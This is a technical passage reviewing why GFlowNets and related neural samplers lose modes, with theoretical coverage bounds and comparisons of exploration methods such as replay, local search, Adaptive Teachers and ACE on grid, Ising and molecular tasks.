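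Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, make the same point about paths with many steps. The average number of samples needed to reach a mode is one divided by the probability of reaching it, which is the product of the probabilities of each step. A mode that lies behind ten steps of probability 0.05 each takes about 10^13 samples to find, and doubling the batch size only halves the number of batches needed.

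Younis and colleagues also compared two ways of training 64 copies of a network on a simulated plant-breeding problem with 1,024 best designs. Copies that averaged their gradients, and so shared one policy, found 20% of these designs. Copies that trained independently found 31% with the same total number of samples. The independent copies presumably did better because they didn't all miss the same designs.

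### A long chain and two rings

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* gives an example in which the size of the network can't be the problem. The states form a line, and at each one the sampler either stops or moves one place along. In a chain of 100 states, stopping at either end earns a reward of 101 and stopping anywhere else earns 1. The rewards sum to 300, so a correct sampler stops at each end with probability 101/300, or about 0.34. The sampler has a separate adjustable stopping probability for each state, so it can represent this target distribution exactly.

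Before training, a sampler moving along a chain of states is equally likely to stop or move on at each one. Its chance of reaching the far end, N moves away, is 0.5^N, which for 99 moves is about one in 6 × 10^29. Early training makes it even more likely to stop at the first state. That state holds 101/110 of the reward in the first ten states, so a sampler that has learned only those ten should stop there about 92% of the time.

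In the experiment, on-policy TB took about 190,000 trajectories to first reach the far end and still hadn't converged after 200,000. It got there only because the states in between have some reward. A sampler that is correct on the first 50 states reaches the fiftieth once in 150 attempts, compared with about once in 6 × 10^14 before training. If the rewards in between were close to zero, they would help much less.

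Adding some random steps is the usual precaution, but it may not be enough. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Avoid What You Know* on a target made of two concentric rings. Each walk starts at the centre of a 37 × 37 grid and takes 35 steps, each moving one cell in one of four directions or staying put. The reward peaks on the rings, which are 3.6 and 14.4 cells from the centre. The outer ring is four times as long as the inner one, so it holds about 80% of the probability. But a completely random walk ends near the inner ring about a third of the time and near the outer ring only about once in a thousand walks.

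The behaviour policy took one step in ten at random and otherwise followed the current forward policy. The GFlowNet concentrated on one high-reward region and under-represented the more distant one. Random steps helped little because a policy that has learned to stop at the inner ring needs about eleven extra steps outward to reach the outer ring. A walk of 35 steps contains only three or four random steps on average, and these can go in any direction. Every path still has some chance of appearing in training, as the convergence theorem requires, but the chance is too small to matter.

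### Collapse in a magnet with two states

A sampler can lose a mode even when the two modes are mirror images, as in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each cell of a 24 × 24 lattice holds a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to match. At the low temperature used in the paper, nearly all the probability lies on states in which most spins are +1 or most are −1. The two groups are equally likely, so the average spin over many samples should be zero.

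Guo and colleagues trained an existing type of diffusion sampler, which starts from a blank lattice and fills in the spins. It quickly collapsed onto one of the two modes, and training on its own samples then reinforced the collapse. The target has a simple structure, since flipping every spin in one mode gives the other. A simple relationship between modes therefore can't prevent collapse if the network doesn't learn it first.

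This sampler's loss was an estimate of the forward KL, not the TB loss. Minimising the forward KL should guard against missing modes, but estimating it directly requires samples from the target, which nobody had. The method instead used the sampler's own paths and weighted each by its target probability divided by its probability under the sampler. A path that never appears has no effect, however large its weight would have been. Guo and colleagues explain that early in training, a few paths with very large weights can dominate the loss. If those few happen to have mostly positive spins, the update favours positive spins, and more of the next batch will have them.

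Changing the measure of mismatch can still matter on an easier target. Whitammer and colleagues found that methods based on the forward KL discovered the four modes of a 128 × 128 grid faster than the alternatives. But the forward KL methods gave uneven probabilities to cells that should have been equally likely, whereas TB found all four modes and reproduced them accurately.

### Unvisited, forgotten or impossible to represent

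A sampler sometimes loses a mode because training never visits it, or visits it too rarely to learn from it. The chain is the clearest case, because for most of the run the data contained no sign of the reward at the far end. Using a larger network or minimizing the loss on those data more exactly would not have revealed it.

A sampler can also lose a mode that it visited from the start. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) studied a target with two bell-shaped modes, which held 80% and 20% of the probability. The sampler consisted of two bell curves, which training moved to reduce the reverse KL. Even when both curves began wide enough to cover both modes, they ended up on the same one.

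*A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) analyses why this happens. Sometimes both curves move to the same mode, and sometimes one settles on a mode while the other's weight shrinks to zero. When the modes are close together, the collapsed arrangement is unstable and training leaves it. Beyond a critical distance it becomes stable, and the starting positions determine whether training ends there. The analysis assumes exact gradients, so more samples would not prevent the collapse. In the two-mode table, by contrast, the gradient always pointed towards recovery but was too weak.

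These results concern continuous samplers trained on the reverse KL. On-policy TB has the same average gradient for the forward policy as the reverse KL, so a GFlowNet could get stuck in similar ways, but how easily this happens would depend on its network and construction steps.

Many methods keep past samples in a replay buffer and train on them again, which can also cause forgetting or make it worse. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) attributes collapse in language models trained with GFlowNet objectives partly to buffers that cover a tiny fraction of the possible texts and repeatedly reinforce it. One symptom is that different outputs begin with almost the same words. Later word choices can't restore the openings the network no longer uses.

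Finally, the network may be unable to represent all the modes at once. Suppose a target puts almost half its probability on 00 and almost half on 11, and a network chooses the second bit without any information about the first. If the network sometimes produces 00 and sometimes 11, it must also sometimes produce 01 and 10. If those two strings are rare enough in the target, the network minimizes the reverse KL by producing only 00 or only 11. Collapse is then the correct solution to the training problem, and making this network visit both modes equally often wouldn't make it an accurate sampler.

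A missing mode doesn't by itself show that the network is too limited. Soletskyi and colleagues studied a model made of two bell curves that could match its target exactly, yet it could still lose a mode. Their more flexible neural sampler captured both modes when the centres were 5 standard deviations apart but collapsed at 6.2, even though the extra distance makes the modes little harder to describe.

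If examples from the missing mode are available, training on them can help identify the cause. If the network learns the mode and keeps it after training returns to the network's own samples, the problem was probably too few visits to the mode. If it learns the mode but then loses it, the problem is retention. If it can't fit the examples together with the other modes even after long training on both, the network may be unable to represent them all, although an optimization failure could look the same.

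## When can off-policy training recover a lost mode?

A sampler that has lost a mode almost never produces paths to it, so examples of those paths have to come from another source. The balance losses can train on paths from any source without correction, but the result depends on which paths the data contain and how often each appears.

### Why any source of paths will do

Neither side of the trajectory balance (TB) condition depends on the behaviour policy, so the loss for a path is the same whether the network generated it or someone entered it by hand. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* that, for any sampler, the gradient of the average TB loss is the average gradient of the path losses. Training resembles fitting a curve to measured points, where the choice of points affects where the fit is good but not which curve passes through all of them.

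The reverse KL is an average over the sampler's own paths, so estimating it from other paths requires importance weights. Each path's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If the current policy gives each step of a 30-step path a probability of 1/2 and the behaviour policy gives each step 1/4, the weight is 2^30, or about a billion, and that one path can dominate the estimate from a whole batch.

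Importance weights also cancel the benefit of finding a lost mode. In the earlier example, the target has two equal modes, A and B, and the sampler produces B with probability one in a million. If half of the training paths lead to B, each of those paths gets a weight of only 0.000002, and the weighted gradient of the reverse KL still averages 0.000014, the same as before.

The TB loss uses the paths at full weight. When half of the data comes from each mode and Z is set to minimize the average loss, that loss rises from 0.00019 to about 48. The gradient becomes about 250,000 times as large as it was on-policy, and it pushes B's probability up. Once both modes have a probability of 1/2, the loss is zero on every path, so the off-policy mix of data introduces no bias.

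### Why it isn't enough to include every path

If every path has some chance of appearing in training, a property called full support, the GFlowNet is guaranteed to sample from the correct distribution only when the loss is zero. Until then, the training data determine which errors can remain.

Suppose a network has one adjustable number u, and the logarithm inside the TB loss is u for one path and u − 2 for another. No value of u balances both paths, so the result of training depends on each path's share of the data, even when the data has full support. If the first path makes up 99% of the data, training settles at u = 0.02, which leaves the second path out of balance by a factor of about 7. If each path makes up half, it settles at u = 1, and both are out of balance by a factor of about 2.7.

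Full support also doesn't limit how long training can take. With four choices at each of 30 steps, there are 4^30 paths, so uniform exploration samples a given path about once in 10^18 tries. At a million paths per second, that would take more than 36,000 years on average. A mode usually contains many paths, but uniform exploration would find even a mode with a million paths only about once in 10^12 tries.

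### How coverage limits the error

The theorem that Hu and colleagues proved makes this dependence on the data exact:

reverse KL + forward KL ≤ c · √(2 · C · L)

- L is the average loss on the training data. Hu and colleagues include a factor of 1/2 in their loss, so 2L is the average of the squared logarithm used in the TB loss above.
- c measures the total disagreement between the forward policy and the target. For TB, it is the sum over all paths of the absolute difference between P_F(τ) and R(x) · P_B(τ | x)/Z, and is at most 2.
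- C is the coverage ratio. Dividing each path's difference by c gives a probability distribution over paths, which is highest where the sampler is most wrong. C is the largest ratio, over all paths, between this distribution and the distribution of the training data.

The proof starts from the fact that the KL divergence between two distributions over objects is never larger than the one between the corresponding distributions over paths. The two path divergences add up to

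sum over τ of [ P_F(τ) − R(x) · P_B(τ | x)/Z ] · log [ Z · P_F(τ) / ( R(x) · P_B(τ | x) ) ]

This logarithm differs from the one in the TB loss only by a constant, which arises because the learned Z may be wrong. The constant drops out because the differences in the first bracket sum to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds what remains by the average squared logarithm, and C accounts for the change from the distribution of errors to the distribution of training data.

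With c = 2 and a loss of 0.01, the bound is about 0.28 if C is 1. For a target with two equal modes, this rules out a sampler that gives either mode less than about 25%. If C is a million, the bound is about 283, which would allow a sampler to give one mode a probability of around 10^−246. The loss would have to fall to 0.00000001 to bring the bound back to 0.28.

For the sampler that has almost lost mode B, c ≈ 1. On its own data, C is 500,000 and 2L is only 0.00019, so the bound on the sum of the two divergences is 9.8, while the true sum is 6.9. With half of the data from each mode, C falls to 1, 2L rises to 48, and the bound equals the true sum. The sampler is equally bad in both cases, but its loss is high only on the second dataset.

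Besides examples of the lost mode, the training data must include paths that the sampler produces too often. In the two-bit example, a network trained only on paths to 11 can reach zero loss by learning Z = 5 and always producing 11.

It is always enough to train on a mixture with half of its paths from the current policy and half from the target. The target half is made by drawing objects from the target and using the backward policy to trace each one back to the start. C is then at most 2/c, and the theorem gives a bound of 2√(cL). For a loss of 0.01 this is at most 0.28, whichever modes the sampler had lost. On a hard problem, nobody can draw objects from the target. A store of known objects can replace those draws only for the modes it contains, and exploration has to find the rest.

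### What a vanishing gradient can hide

Training often ends because the gradient has become very small, even though the loss is still above zero. Hu and colleagues split the remaining imbalance into a part that a small change to the network's parameters could reduce and a part, the parameterization residual, that no such change could reduce. The residual has no effect on the gradient. In the example with one adjustable number u and equal shares of data, the gradient is zero at u = 1 even though neither path balances.

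A table that stores a separate number for every choice at every state has no residual. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so it may have one. For both cases, Hu and colleagues prove that

reverse KL + forward KL ≤ c · ( √C · ε + (M/λ) · size of the gradient )

Here ε is the largest residual, and M is an upper bound on how strongly the imbalances respond to the parameters on the paths where the sampler is wrong. λ is a lower bound on the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix built from those responses, and it is small when some useful change to the parameters barely shows in the training data. For a tabular sampler with finite coverage and λ above zero, a gradient of exactly zero means that the sampler is correct.

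A small but nonzero gradient can be much weaker evidence that the error is small. For the sampler that has almost lost mode B, on-policy data give a λ of about one in a million, because the parameter that controls B mainly affects paths that almost never appear. Its gradient of 0.000014 is therefore compatible with a large error, and the bound is about 17. The sampler on the long chain of states had the same problem, even though it had a separate parameter for each state and so left no residual.

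Some of the remaining error comes from the type of network. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use graph neural networks, which can't distinguish certain different graphs. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) proves that such GFlowNets can approximate any distribution over trees under mild conditions, but that none of them can correctly sample some simple targets over other graphs. More off-policy data would not help in those cases. The paper's remedy is to give the forward policy the graph that each possible step would produce as input, so that it can distinguish more of the choices.

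Hu and colleagues also bound how fast training converges. With a fixed distribution of training data and step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, the expected loss after T updates is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T). The sum of the two divergences is then at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T). Training can reduce only the 1/√T term, and halving it takes four times as many updates. These results assume a smooth loss, gradient estimates with limited noise, and values of C and λ that stay within fixed limits throughout training.

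If the behaviour policy changes during training, Hu and colleagues also require that the sensitivity of the loss to changes in the data, multiplied by the rate at which the data change with the network, be less than √λ. Drawing three quarters of the data from a fixed store of paths halves the bound on sensitivity, but if λ is one in a million, the product must still be below 0.001. A backward policy trained on a separate objective must also converge faster than the step size shrinks.

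The paper is purely theoretical, and Hu and colleagues say that its conditions need to be checked for neural networks. The constants in its rates grow as coverage gets worse, so the rates are less reassuring for a lost mode than they look.

### How one wrong step affects the whole distribution

The coverage bound combines all errors into one average, but an error's effect also depends on how much flow passes through the step where it occurs. Da Silva and colleagues start from a perfectly balanced GFlowNet and send an extra amount of flow δ into one state, from which it spreads to the objects below. They measure the damage by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It must lie between

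δ/(Z + δ) · (1 − the target probability of all objects below the state)

and

δ/(Z + δ) · (1 − the smallest target probability of any object below the state)

For example, a binary tree might have 1,024 equally likely objects. Doubling the flow into one of the first two branches, and sharing it equally among the objects there, raises that branch's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a total variation distance of 1/6. Doubling the flow into a single object gives a distance of only about 0.001. The first error also cuts the probability of every object in the other branch by a third, so an early error can leave a distant mode with too little probability.

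Da Silva and colleagues gave early steps less weight, although the preceding argument might suggest giving them more. They divided each step's detailed balance loss by the number of finished objects still reachable after that step, so that early steps would not dominate training. This sped up learning on evolutionary trees and sets, where early steps had the largest losses, but made little difference on sequences and grids.

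### Broader data can make training worse

Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that GFlowNets can be quite sensitive to off-policy data. Their test problem used all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours, few enough to compute the sampler's distribution exactly. The easiest reward depended on the number of nodes of each colour. A harder one depended on whether nodes had an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour, and the hardest on certain tightly connected groups of four nodes.

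Offline training used finished graphs drawn from a fixed distribution, with a path traced back from each one. On the harder tasks, the choice of distribution affected convergence, "sometimes to a catastrophic degree". This happened even when the data included every graph, so missing graphs can't explain it. Multiplying the network's flow at a graph by its probability of stopping there still gave a reasonable estimate of the reward, but the network had not learned a forward policy that reached the graphs in the right proportions.

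They then mixed the current policy with one that reaches every graph equally often. On the harder tasks, on-policy training gave the better distribution, but uniform exploration gave better reward estimates. Offline training worked adequately on simpler sequence and grid problems. One possible explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that paths traced back from finished graphs seldom include the wrong turns that the forward policy takes too often.

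Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, reach a similar conclusion about exploring for high rewards. They argue that training needs the steps with the largest imbalance, which change with every update and may not lead to high rewards. In their tests on causal graphs with ten variables, adding a local search for high-reward graphs raised the average reward of the best 100 graphs but made them less diverse. Such a search can help find modes without improving the sampled distribution.

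On other targets, such as the low-temperature Ising model, off-policy data make a large difference. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reprints results that Carter and colleagues obtained with diffusion samplers on a 16 × 16 lattice, including a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The lower bound is below log Z by the reverse KL over paths, and the upper bound is above it by the forward KL, so the gap between the bounds is the sum of the two KLs, which the coverage theorem limits.

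At the lower of the two temperatures, on-policy TB gave a lower bound of 309.8 and an upper bound of 377.9, a gap of 68. Adding a replay buffer reduced the gap to 0.14. The true value is about 310.5, so the on-policy lower bound was too low by about 0.7. This is close to log 2, the reverse KL of a sampler that has lost one of two equal modes. The replay buffer probably helped because early samples included both modes and the buffer kept them. The buffer could not have supplied a mode that the sampler had never visited.

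### Policy gradients give up some of this freedom

Policy-gradient methods train the forward policy to reduce the reverse KL, normally on its own samples. Niu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the balance losses have the advantage of accepting off-policy data, but argue that a good behaviour policy is hard to design when the modes are far apart, and that it has to change from one problem to the next. They instead make the estimate of the on-policy gradient less noisy. A second network predicts how well the current policy will do from each state, and the gradient estimate weights each step by how much better or worse it turns out than predicted.

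Zykova-Myzina and colleagues adapted proximal policy optimization (PPO) into a method called Ent-PPO. It gives a reward of log P_B(s | s′) for each construction step and log R(x) for the finished object, plus a bonus for randomness in the policy. The average total equals log Z minus the reverse KL over paths, so maximizing it gives the correct sampler. The original GFlowNet paper also used PPO, but without the step rewards or the bonus. The best policy under that objective always produces the single object with the highest reward, which is consistent with the mode collapse the paper reported.

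Ent-PPO collects a batch of paths from the current policy and uses it for K rounds of updates. After the first round, the paths are slightly off-policy. The method corrects for this with importance weights on individual steps, which it clips to remove any incentive to move the policy too far from the one that generated the data. Another term accounts for the change in randomness. Without that term, the method ended up less accurate at K = 16 and K = 32, and without clipping it failed.

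On three problems with up to about 160,000 objects, where exact comparison was possible, Ent-PPO with one round of updates matched or beat TB, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance. Further rounds made it learn faster. On the larger problem of building small molecules atom by atom, TB matched Ent-PPO's lower bound on log Z but did much worse on a measure of how well the sampler covers a set of known molecules. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues interpret this as a sign of mode collapse, though the measure does not test coverage of modes outside the set. On the low-temperature Ising model, the two methods were almost equal, with gaps of 0.04 for TB and 0.03 for Ent-PPO.

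These results show that a sampler can avoid losing modes without unusual data, at least when its own early samples reach them, but not that it could recover a lost mode. Better estimation reduces gradient noise, but the average gradient towards an almost lost mode stays just as weak.

The reward between the modes also matters. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues also tested TRPO, an older policy-gradient method, on grids. With a reward of 0.001 between the modes, TRPO learned slowly or failed to reach comparable accuracy within the training budget. It learned much faster when that reward was 0.01.

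Niu, Wu and Qian's 2026 paper partly restores off-policy training with an offline variant. The variant takes finished objects from any source, traces paths back from them with the backward policy, and trains the forward policy on those paths with a balance loss. The policy gradient then updates only the backward policy.

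## Which exploration methods find more modes?

Off-policy training can recover a lost mode only if it has paths to that mode to train on, and exploration methods supply those paths. The methods that need little extra compute vary what the sampler already does, so they mostly reach objects close to ones it has found. More elaborate methods train extra samplers to explore other regions, or divide up the objects so that training can't concentrate on a single region.

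### A grid with a decoy

Kim and colleagues compared several of these methods on a deceptive version of the grid problem. The hardest setting has four dimensions with 32 positions along each, numbered 0 to 31, or about a million cells. Walks follow the same rules as on the original grid and start where every coordinate is 0. With uᵢ = |xᵢ/31 − 0.5|, the reward is

R(x) = 0.00001 + 0.1 · [every uᵢ is below 0.1] + 2 · [every uᵢ is between 0.3 and 0.4]

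where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A coordinate satisfies the last condition if it lies between 3.1 and 6.2 or between 24.8 and 27.9, so it must be 4, 5, 6, 25, 26 or 27. Six values on each of four axes give 6⁴ = 1,296 high-reward cells. These form 2⁴ = 16 blocks of 3⁴ = 81 cells, separated by cells with almost no reward. The decoy is a block in the middle of the grid with a reward of 0.1.

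Some blocks are much harder to reach than others. The nearest begins 16 steps from the start and the farthest 100 steps. An untrained sampler that chooses with equal probability among the four moves and stopping takes at least 16 steps in about 3% of walks, but at least 100 steps in only about one walk in five billion.

### Random steps and tempering

The simplest method makes a small share of the sampler's steps random. This adds almost no computation, but it helped little on the two rings. Kim and colleagues made one step in a hundred random, so a walk to the farthest block would contain about one random step. On two-dimensional versions of the grid, training with random steps found fewer high-reward cells than plain on-policy training (555 against 645 with sides of 128, and 673 against 734 with sides of 256).

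Tempering the policy moves the probabilities of its actions closer to equal. On the chain of 100 states, making them fully equal would only restore the untrained policy, which almost never reaches the far end. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* reports that neither tempering nor random steps solved the chain.

Tempering can also apply to the reward, by training an exploratory sampler on R(x)^β with β below 1. If β is 0.25, a high-reward cell on the deceptive grid is 21 times as likely as a background cell, instead of 200,000 times, which makes the valleys easy to cross. But background cells are so numerous that only about 2.5% of samples from the flattened target would land on high-reward cells.

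### Replay

A replay buffer stores finished objects with their rewards. The program can then trace new paths back from these objects and make extra updates without evaluating the reward again. In the grid experiments, replay doubled the number of updates for the same number of reward evaluations.

Replaying objects from the buffer by reward favours the best ones found so far, while replaying by loss favours those on which the sampler is most wrong, including some with little or no reward.

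A replay buffer can't supply a mode that the sampler hasn't visited, but replay still leads to new objects. Training on one cell raises the probability of the steps towards it, so later walks end nearby. A few visits to a block can therefore lead to good coverage of that block, but they don't guide the sampler to another block on the far side of the grid.

A method can find more modes and still be a less accurate sampler. On the two-dimensional grid of side 128, replay by reward found all 676 high-reward cells, while on-policy training found 645. But replay's L1 distance from the target, the average absolute difference in probability per cell, was about twice that of on-policy training. Kim and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer prevents collapse but makes the policy harder to fit.

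Replay by reward found more cells than replay by loss on every grid except the easiest, where both found nearly all of them. Replay by loss did better on the largest of four biological and chemical tasks, designing RNA sequences of 14 letters.

### Local search

Local search undoes some of the construction steps of a finished object with the backward policy, then completes the object again with the forward policy. It either keeps the new version if the reward is higher, or decides at random whether to keep it, using a rule like the one in MCMC. The improved objects then become training data.

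How far the search can move depends on how much of each path it undoes. Kim and colleagues undid the last half. From a cell at (26, 26, 26, 26), this leaves every coordinate near 13. Steps can only raise coordinates, so the only high-reward block still within reach is the one the cell came from. From (5, 5, 5, 5), all 16 blocks stay within reach, but the rebuilding policy has usually learned to stop nearby. Undoing every step would remove this limit but would be the same as drawing a fresh sample.

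Local search is therefore a way to improve or fill in a known region. A sampler with local search still did worse at designing eight-letter DNA sequences than one trained with the Teacher method described below. Combining the two improved coverage further.

### Changing the update instead of the data

Two recent methods leave the source of paths alone and change how training uses them. Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, put unequal weights on the two policies. For a path of n steps, their version of trajectory balance is

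ωⁿ · Z · P_F(τ) = (1 − ω)ⁿ · R(x) · P_B(τ | x)

Setting ω = 0.5 gives the ordinary condition. Lower values keep the policy more random for longer, and higher values concentrate it on high rewards sooner.

Any fixed ω other than 0.5 can change the target distribution. If every path to x has n steps, the condition implies that x is sampled with probability proportional to R(x) · ((1 − ω)/ω)ⁿ. With ω = 0.4, an object that takes ten more steps to build than another with the same reward would be sampled about 58 times as often. Chen and colleagues therefore start with an unequal weight and gradually return it to 0.5. If all paths have the same length, the factor ((1 − ω)/ω)ⁿ is a constant that the learned Z absorbs, so the target stays the same.

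They report up to ten times as many modes, but they count every distinct sample above a reward threshold as a mode. On one set-building task, the count with detailed balance rose from 24.8 to 55.8. They attribute the gains on these tasks to stronger exploitation of reward, so some of the additional samples may come from regions the sampler had already found.

Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, rescale each update by how much it would change the distribution over paths. In the example of two equal modes, this would divide the tiny gradient towards the almost lost mode by a similarly tiny number. With q at one in a million, the gradient would grow from 0.000014 to about 14. But that calculation uses exact averages, and a real batch would almost never contain the lost mode, so there would usually be no gradient towards it to rescale. They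 describe their method as a complement to exploration.

### The Adaptive Teachers algorithm

A second sampler can search for regions where the first one is wrong. In Adaptive Teachers, the method of Kim and colleagues, the Student is the sampler that should end up matching the target. The Teacher is another GFlowNet that builds the same kind of object with the same steps, but its reward is high where the Student's loss is high:

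log R_T(x) = average of log( c + w(τ) · δ(τ)² ) + α · log R(x)

Here δ(τ) is the logarithm inside the Student's TB loss, and the average is over paths traced back from x, though one path is enough in practice. The weight w(τ) is 20 if the Student produces the path too rarely and 1 otherwise. The small constant c keeps the logarithm finite, and α sets how strongly the Teacher also favours high reward.

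Each round of training has six steps:

1. Choose a source of paths: the Student, the Teacher or a replay buffer. On the grids, Kim and colleagues alternated between Student and Teacher without a buffer.
2. Draw a batch of paths from that source. For the buffer, this means picking stored objects and tracing paths back from them.
3. If desired, improve the objects with local search.
4. Compute each object's reward and the Student's loss, and from these the Teacher's reward.
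5. Update both samplers on the same paths with the TB loss. The Student's target uses R(x), and the Teacher's uses R_T(x).
6. Store the objects, with both rewards, in the buffer.

In the two-mode example, a path to the lost mode had a loss of about 191, while paths to the other mode had almost none. The weight multiplies 191 by 20, so the Teacher's target puts nearly all its probability on the lost mode. As the Student learns that mode, its loss falls and the Teacher's target moves elsewhere. If the Student becomes exact, the Teacher's reward becomes c · R(x)^α, which makes every object equally likely when α is 0.

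The Teacher has an advantage over a buffer because its reward is defined even for objects nobody has sampled, and its network may predict high loss outside the regions it has visited. But it still has to learn its target from sampled paths. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in a much larger space the Teacher could itself collapse onto some of the missing modes, and they suggest using several Teachers to address this.

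### Results on the deceptive grid

Each method had 384,000 reward evaluations on the four-dimensional grid of side 32. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | High-reward cells found | Share of 1,296 | L1 distance (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy TB | 16.6 | 1.3% | 1.635 |
| Random steps | 24.2 | 1.9% | 1.634 |
| Novelty bonus | 24.6 | 1.9% | 1.664 |
| Replay by loss | 46.6 | 3.6% | 1.639 |
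| Replay by reward | 120.4 | 9.3% | 1.648 |
| Teacher | 246.6 | 19.0% | 1.634 |

(The novelty bonus adds to the reward of unfamiliar states. A network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network, and a large copying error marks a state as unfamiliar.)

The Teacher found 15 times as many high-reward cells as on-policy training but still missed four fifths of them. Kim and colleagues count each cell as a mode, so these figures don't show how many of the 16 blocks each method reached. On-policy training's 16.6 cells could all lie in one block, while the Teacher's 247 must lie in at least four. Drawing 384,000 cells uniformly at random would find about 400 high-reward cells. Random drawing works here because every combination of coordinates is a valid cell and about one in 800 has a high reward, but it wouldn't be practical among 10^16 molecules.

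The L1 distances barely differ. The Teacher and random steps have the same distance, although the Teacher found ten times as many cells, and replay by reward did slightly worse than on-policy training. The experiment is therefore evidence that the Teacher finds more cells, but not that the final Student samples the target more accurately. On the easier two-dimensional grid of side 256, the Teacher improved both discovery and accuracy. It found 2,453 of 2,601 cells and cut the L1 distance from 1.74 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.94 × 10⁻⁵.

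The four-dimensional distances are also lower than the printed reward formula allows. Under that formula, the 1,296 cells hold about 95% of the probability, and a sampler that reached only 17 of them would have a distance of at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The experiment may have used a slightly different reward, so these distances can't be converted into a share of missing probability.

The result depends strongly on α, which was 0 on the grids. With α = 0.5, the Teacher found only 85.6 cells, fewer than replay by reward, although Kim and colleagues write that this setting still outperforms the other methods. The Teacher probably found fewer cells because α = 0.5 multiplies its reward for a high-reward cell by about 450 relative to a background cell, which keeps it near the blocks it knows instead of crossing the background to find others. The extra weight on undersampled paths mattered less than α,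 since the Teacher found 253 cells without it. On the DNA task, α = 0.5 worked better than 0.

The choice of loss also matters. With detailed balance instead of TB, on-policy training found 6.8 cells and the Teacher 345.

### Simpler second samplers

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* proposes a simpler reward for the second sampler, R(x) + λL, where L is the main sampler's loss. On ordinary two-dimensional grids, this method came slightly closer to the target than Adaptive Teachers, though the differences were within the variation between runs. The original Teacher often failed numerically on large grids when its settings differed from the published ones.

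The paper also tested sibling-augmented GFlowNets, an earlier method whose second sampler targets novel states instead of high-loss ones. On an ordinary four-dimensional grid of side 16, on-policy TB had an average error of 28.6 × 10⁻⁶ per cell. Multiplying by the 65,536 cells and halving gives a total variation distance of 0.94, the same as for a sampler that covers just one of the 16 corners. Both methods with a second sampler reduced the distance to about 0.07. They must have reached the distant corners, but the target is regular, so finding some corners helps to predict the others.

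Guiding exploration by loss worked better than guiding it by novelty on strings of balanced parentheses written as bits. On 48-bit strings, the loss-guided method produced 7,553 different valid strings, compared with 35 for the novelty method and 54 for on-policy TB. The paper suggests that a novelty bonus wastes effort on new strings that the network already handles correctly.

At 24 bits, on-policy TB found more different strings than the loss-guided method, 15,309 against 7,770. The gap may only reflect how many samples each count used, since a perfect sampler would produce about 15,400 different strings in 16,000 draws and about 7,850 in 8,000.

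### ACE and divergent trajectory balance

In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues object that the Teacher's reward combines two quantities that aren't comparable. R(x) may be a binding strength or a posterior probability, while the loss is a network's training error. If the two are badly balanced, the Teacher keeps sampling high-reward regions that the Student has already learned. The fall from 246.6 cells to 85.6 when Kim and colleagues raised α is consistent with this. The objection is weaker when α is 0, because the reward term disappears.

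Their alternative, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), compares reward with reward. The main sampler's implied reward for an object is R̂(x) = Z · P(x), which one path is enough to estimate. An object counts as covered if R̂(x) is at least η · R(x), where η is a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3 in the main experiments. A second sampler, the explorer, then has to satisfy divergent trajectory balance:

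Z_E · P_E(τ) = R(x)^β · P_B(τ | x) if x is not covered

Z_E · P_E(τ) = 0 if x is covered

Z_E, P_E and P_B here belong to the explorer. A single loss enforces both conditions:

L_E(τ) = ( log [ Z_E · P_E(τ) / ( R(x)^β · P_B(τ | x) ) + 1 if x is covered ] )²

For an uncovered object, this is the ordinary TB loss with a tempered reward. For a covered object, the added 1 means that the loss reaches zero only if the explorer never produces the path. When the loss is zero on all paths, the explorer samples only uncovered objects, with probability proportional to R(x)^β.

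The main sampler trains on its own paths with weight Z/(Z + Z_E) and on the explorer's paths with weight Z_E/(Z + Z_E). Suppose modes A and B each have a total reward of 1, and the main sampler has learned only A, so Z = 1. With β = 1, an explorer that has learned B has Z_E = 1, so each source gets half the weight. The explorer stops sampling B when the main sampler's implied reward for B reaches a fifth of the true value. By then, the main sampler reaches B with probability of about 1/6, which is often enough to finish learning it through on-policy training.

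Dall'Antonia and colleagues also prove that if both samplers collapse onto the same objects, the average gradient pushes the explorer away from them. The proof doesn't show how quickly the explorer leaves, and the push can be tiny because it is proportional to the gradient of the explorer's probability of landing elsewhere. If that probability is one in a million and a single log-odds parameter controls it, the push is about 0.0000007, weaker than the reverse KL gradient that failed in the two-mode example. In practice, the explorer also takes 5% to 30% of its steps at random.

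In the experiments, ACE fitted the two-ring target and a 16 × 16 grid better than Adaptive Teachers, sibling-augmented GFlowNets and ordinary random exploration. When designing antimicrobial peptides (short proteins) from about 10^13 candidates, it found roughly ten times as many different peptides that a classifier rated at least 95% likely to work. Peptides that differ by one amino acid count as different, so ACE didn't necessarily find ten times as many separated modes, but its peptides were also more spread out on a two-dimensional map.

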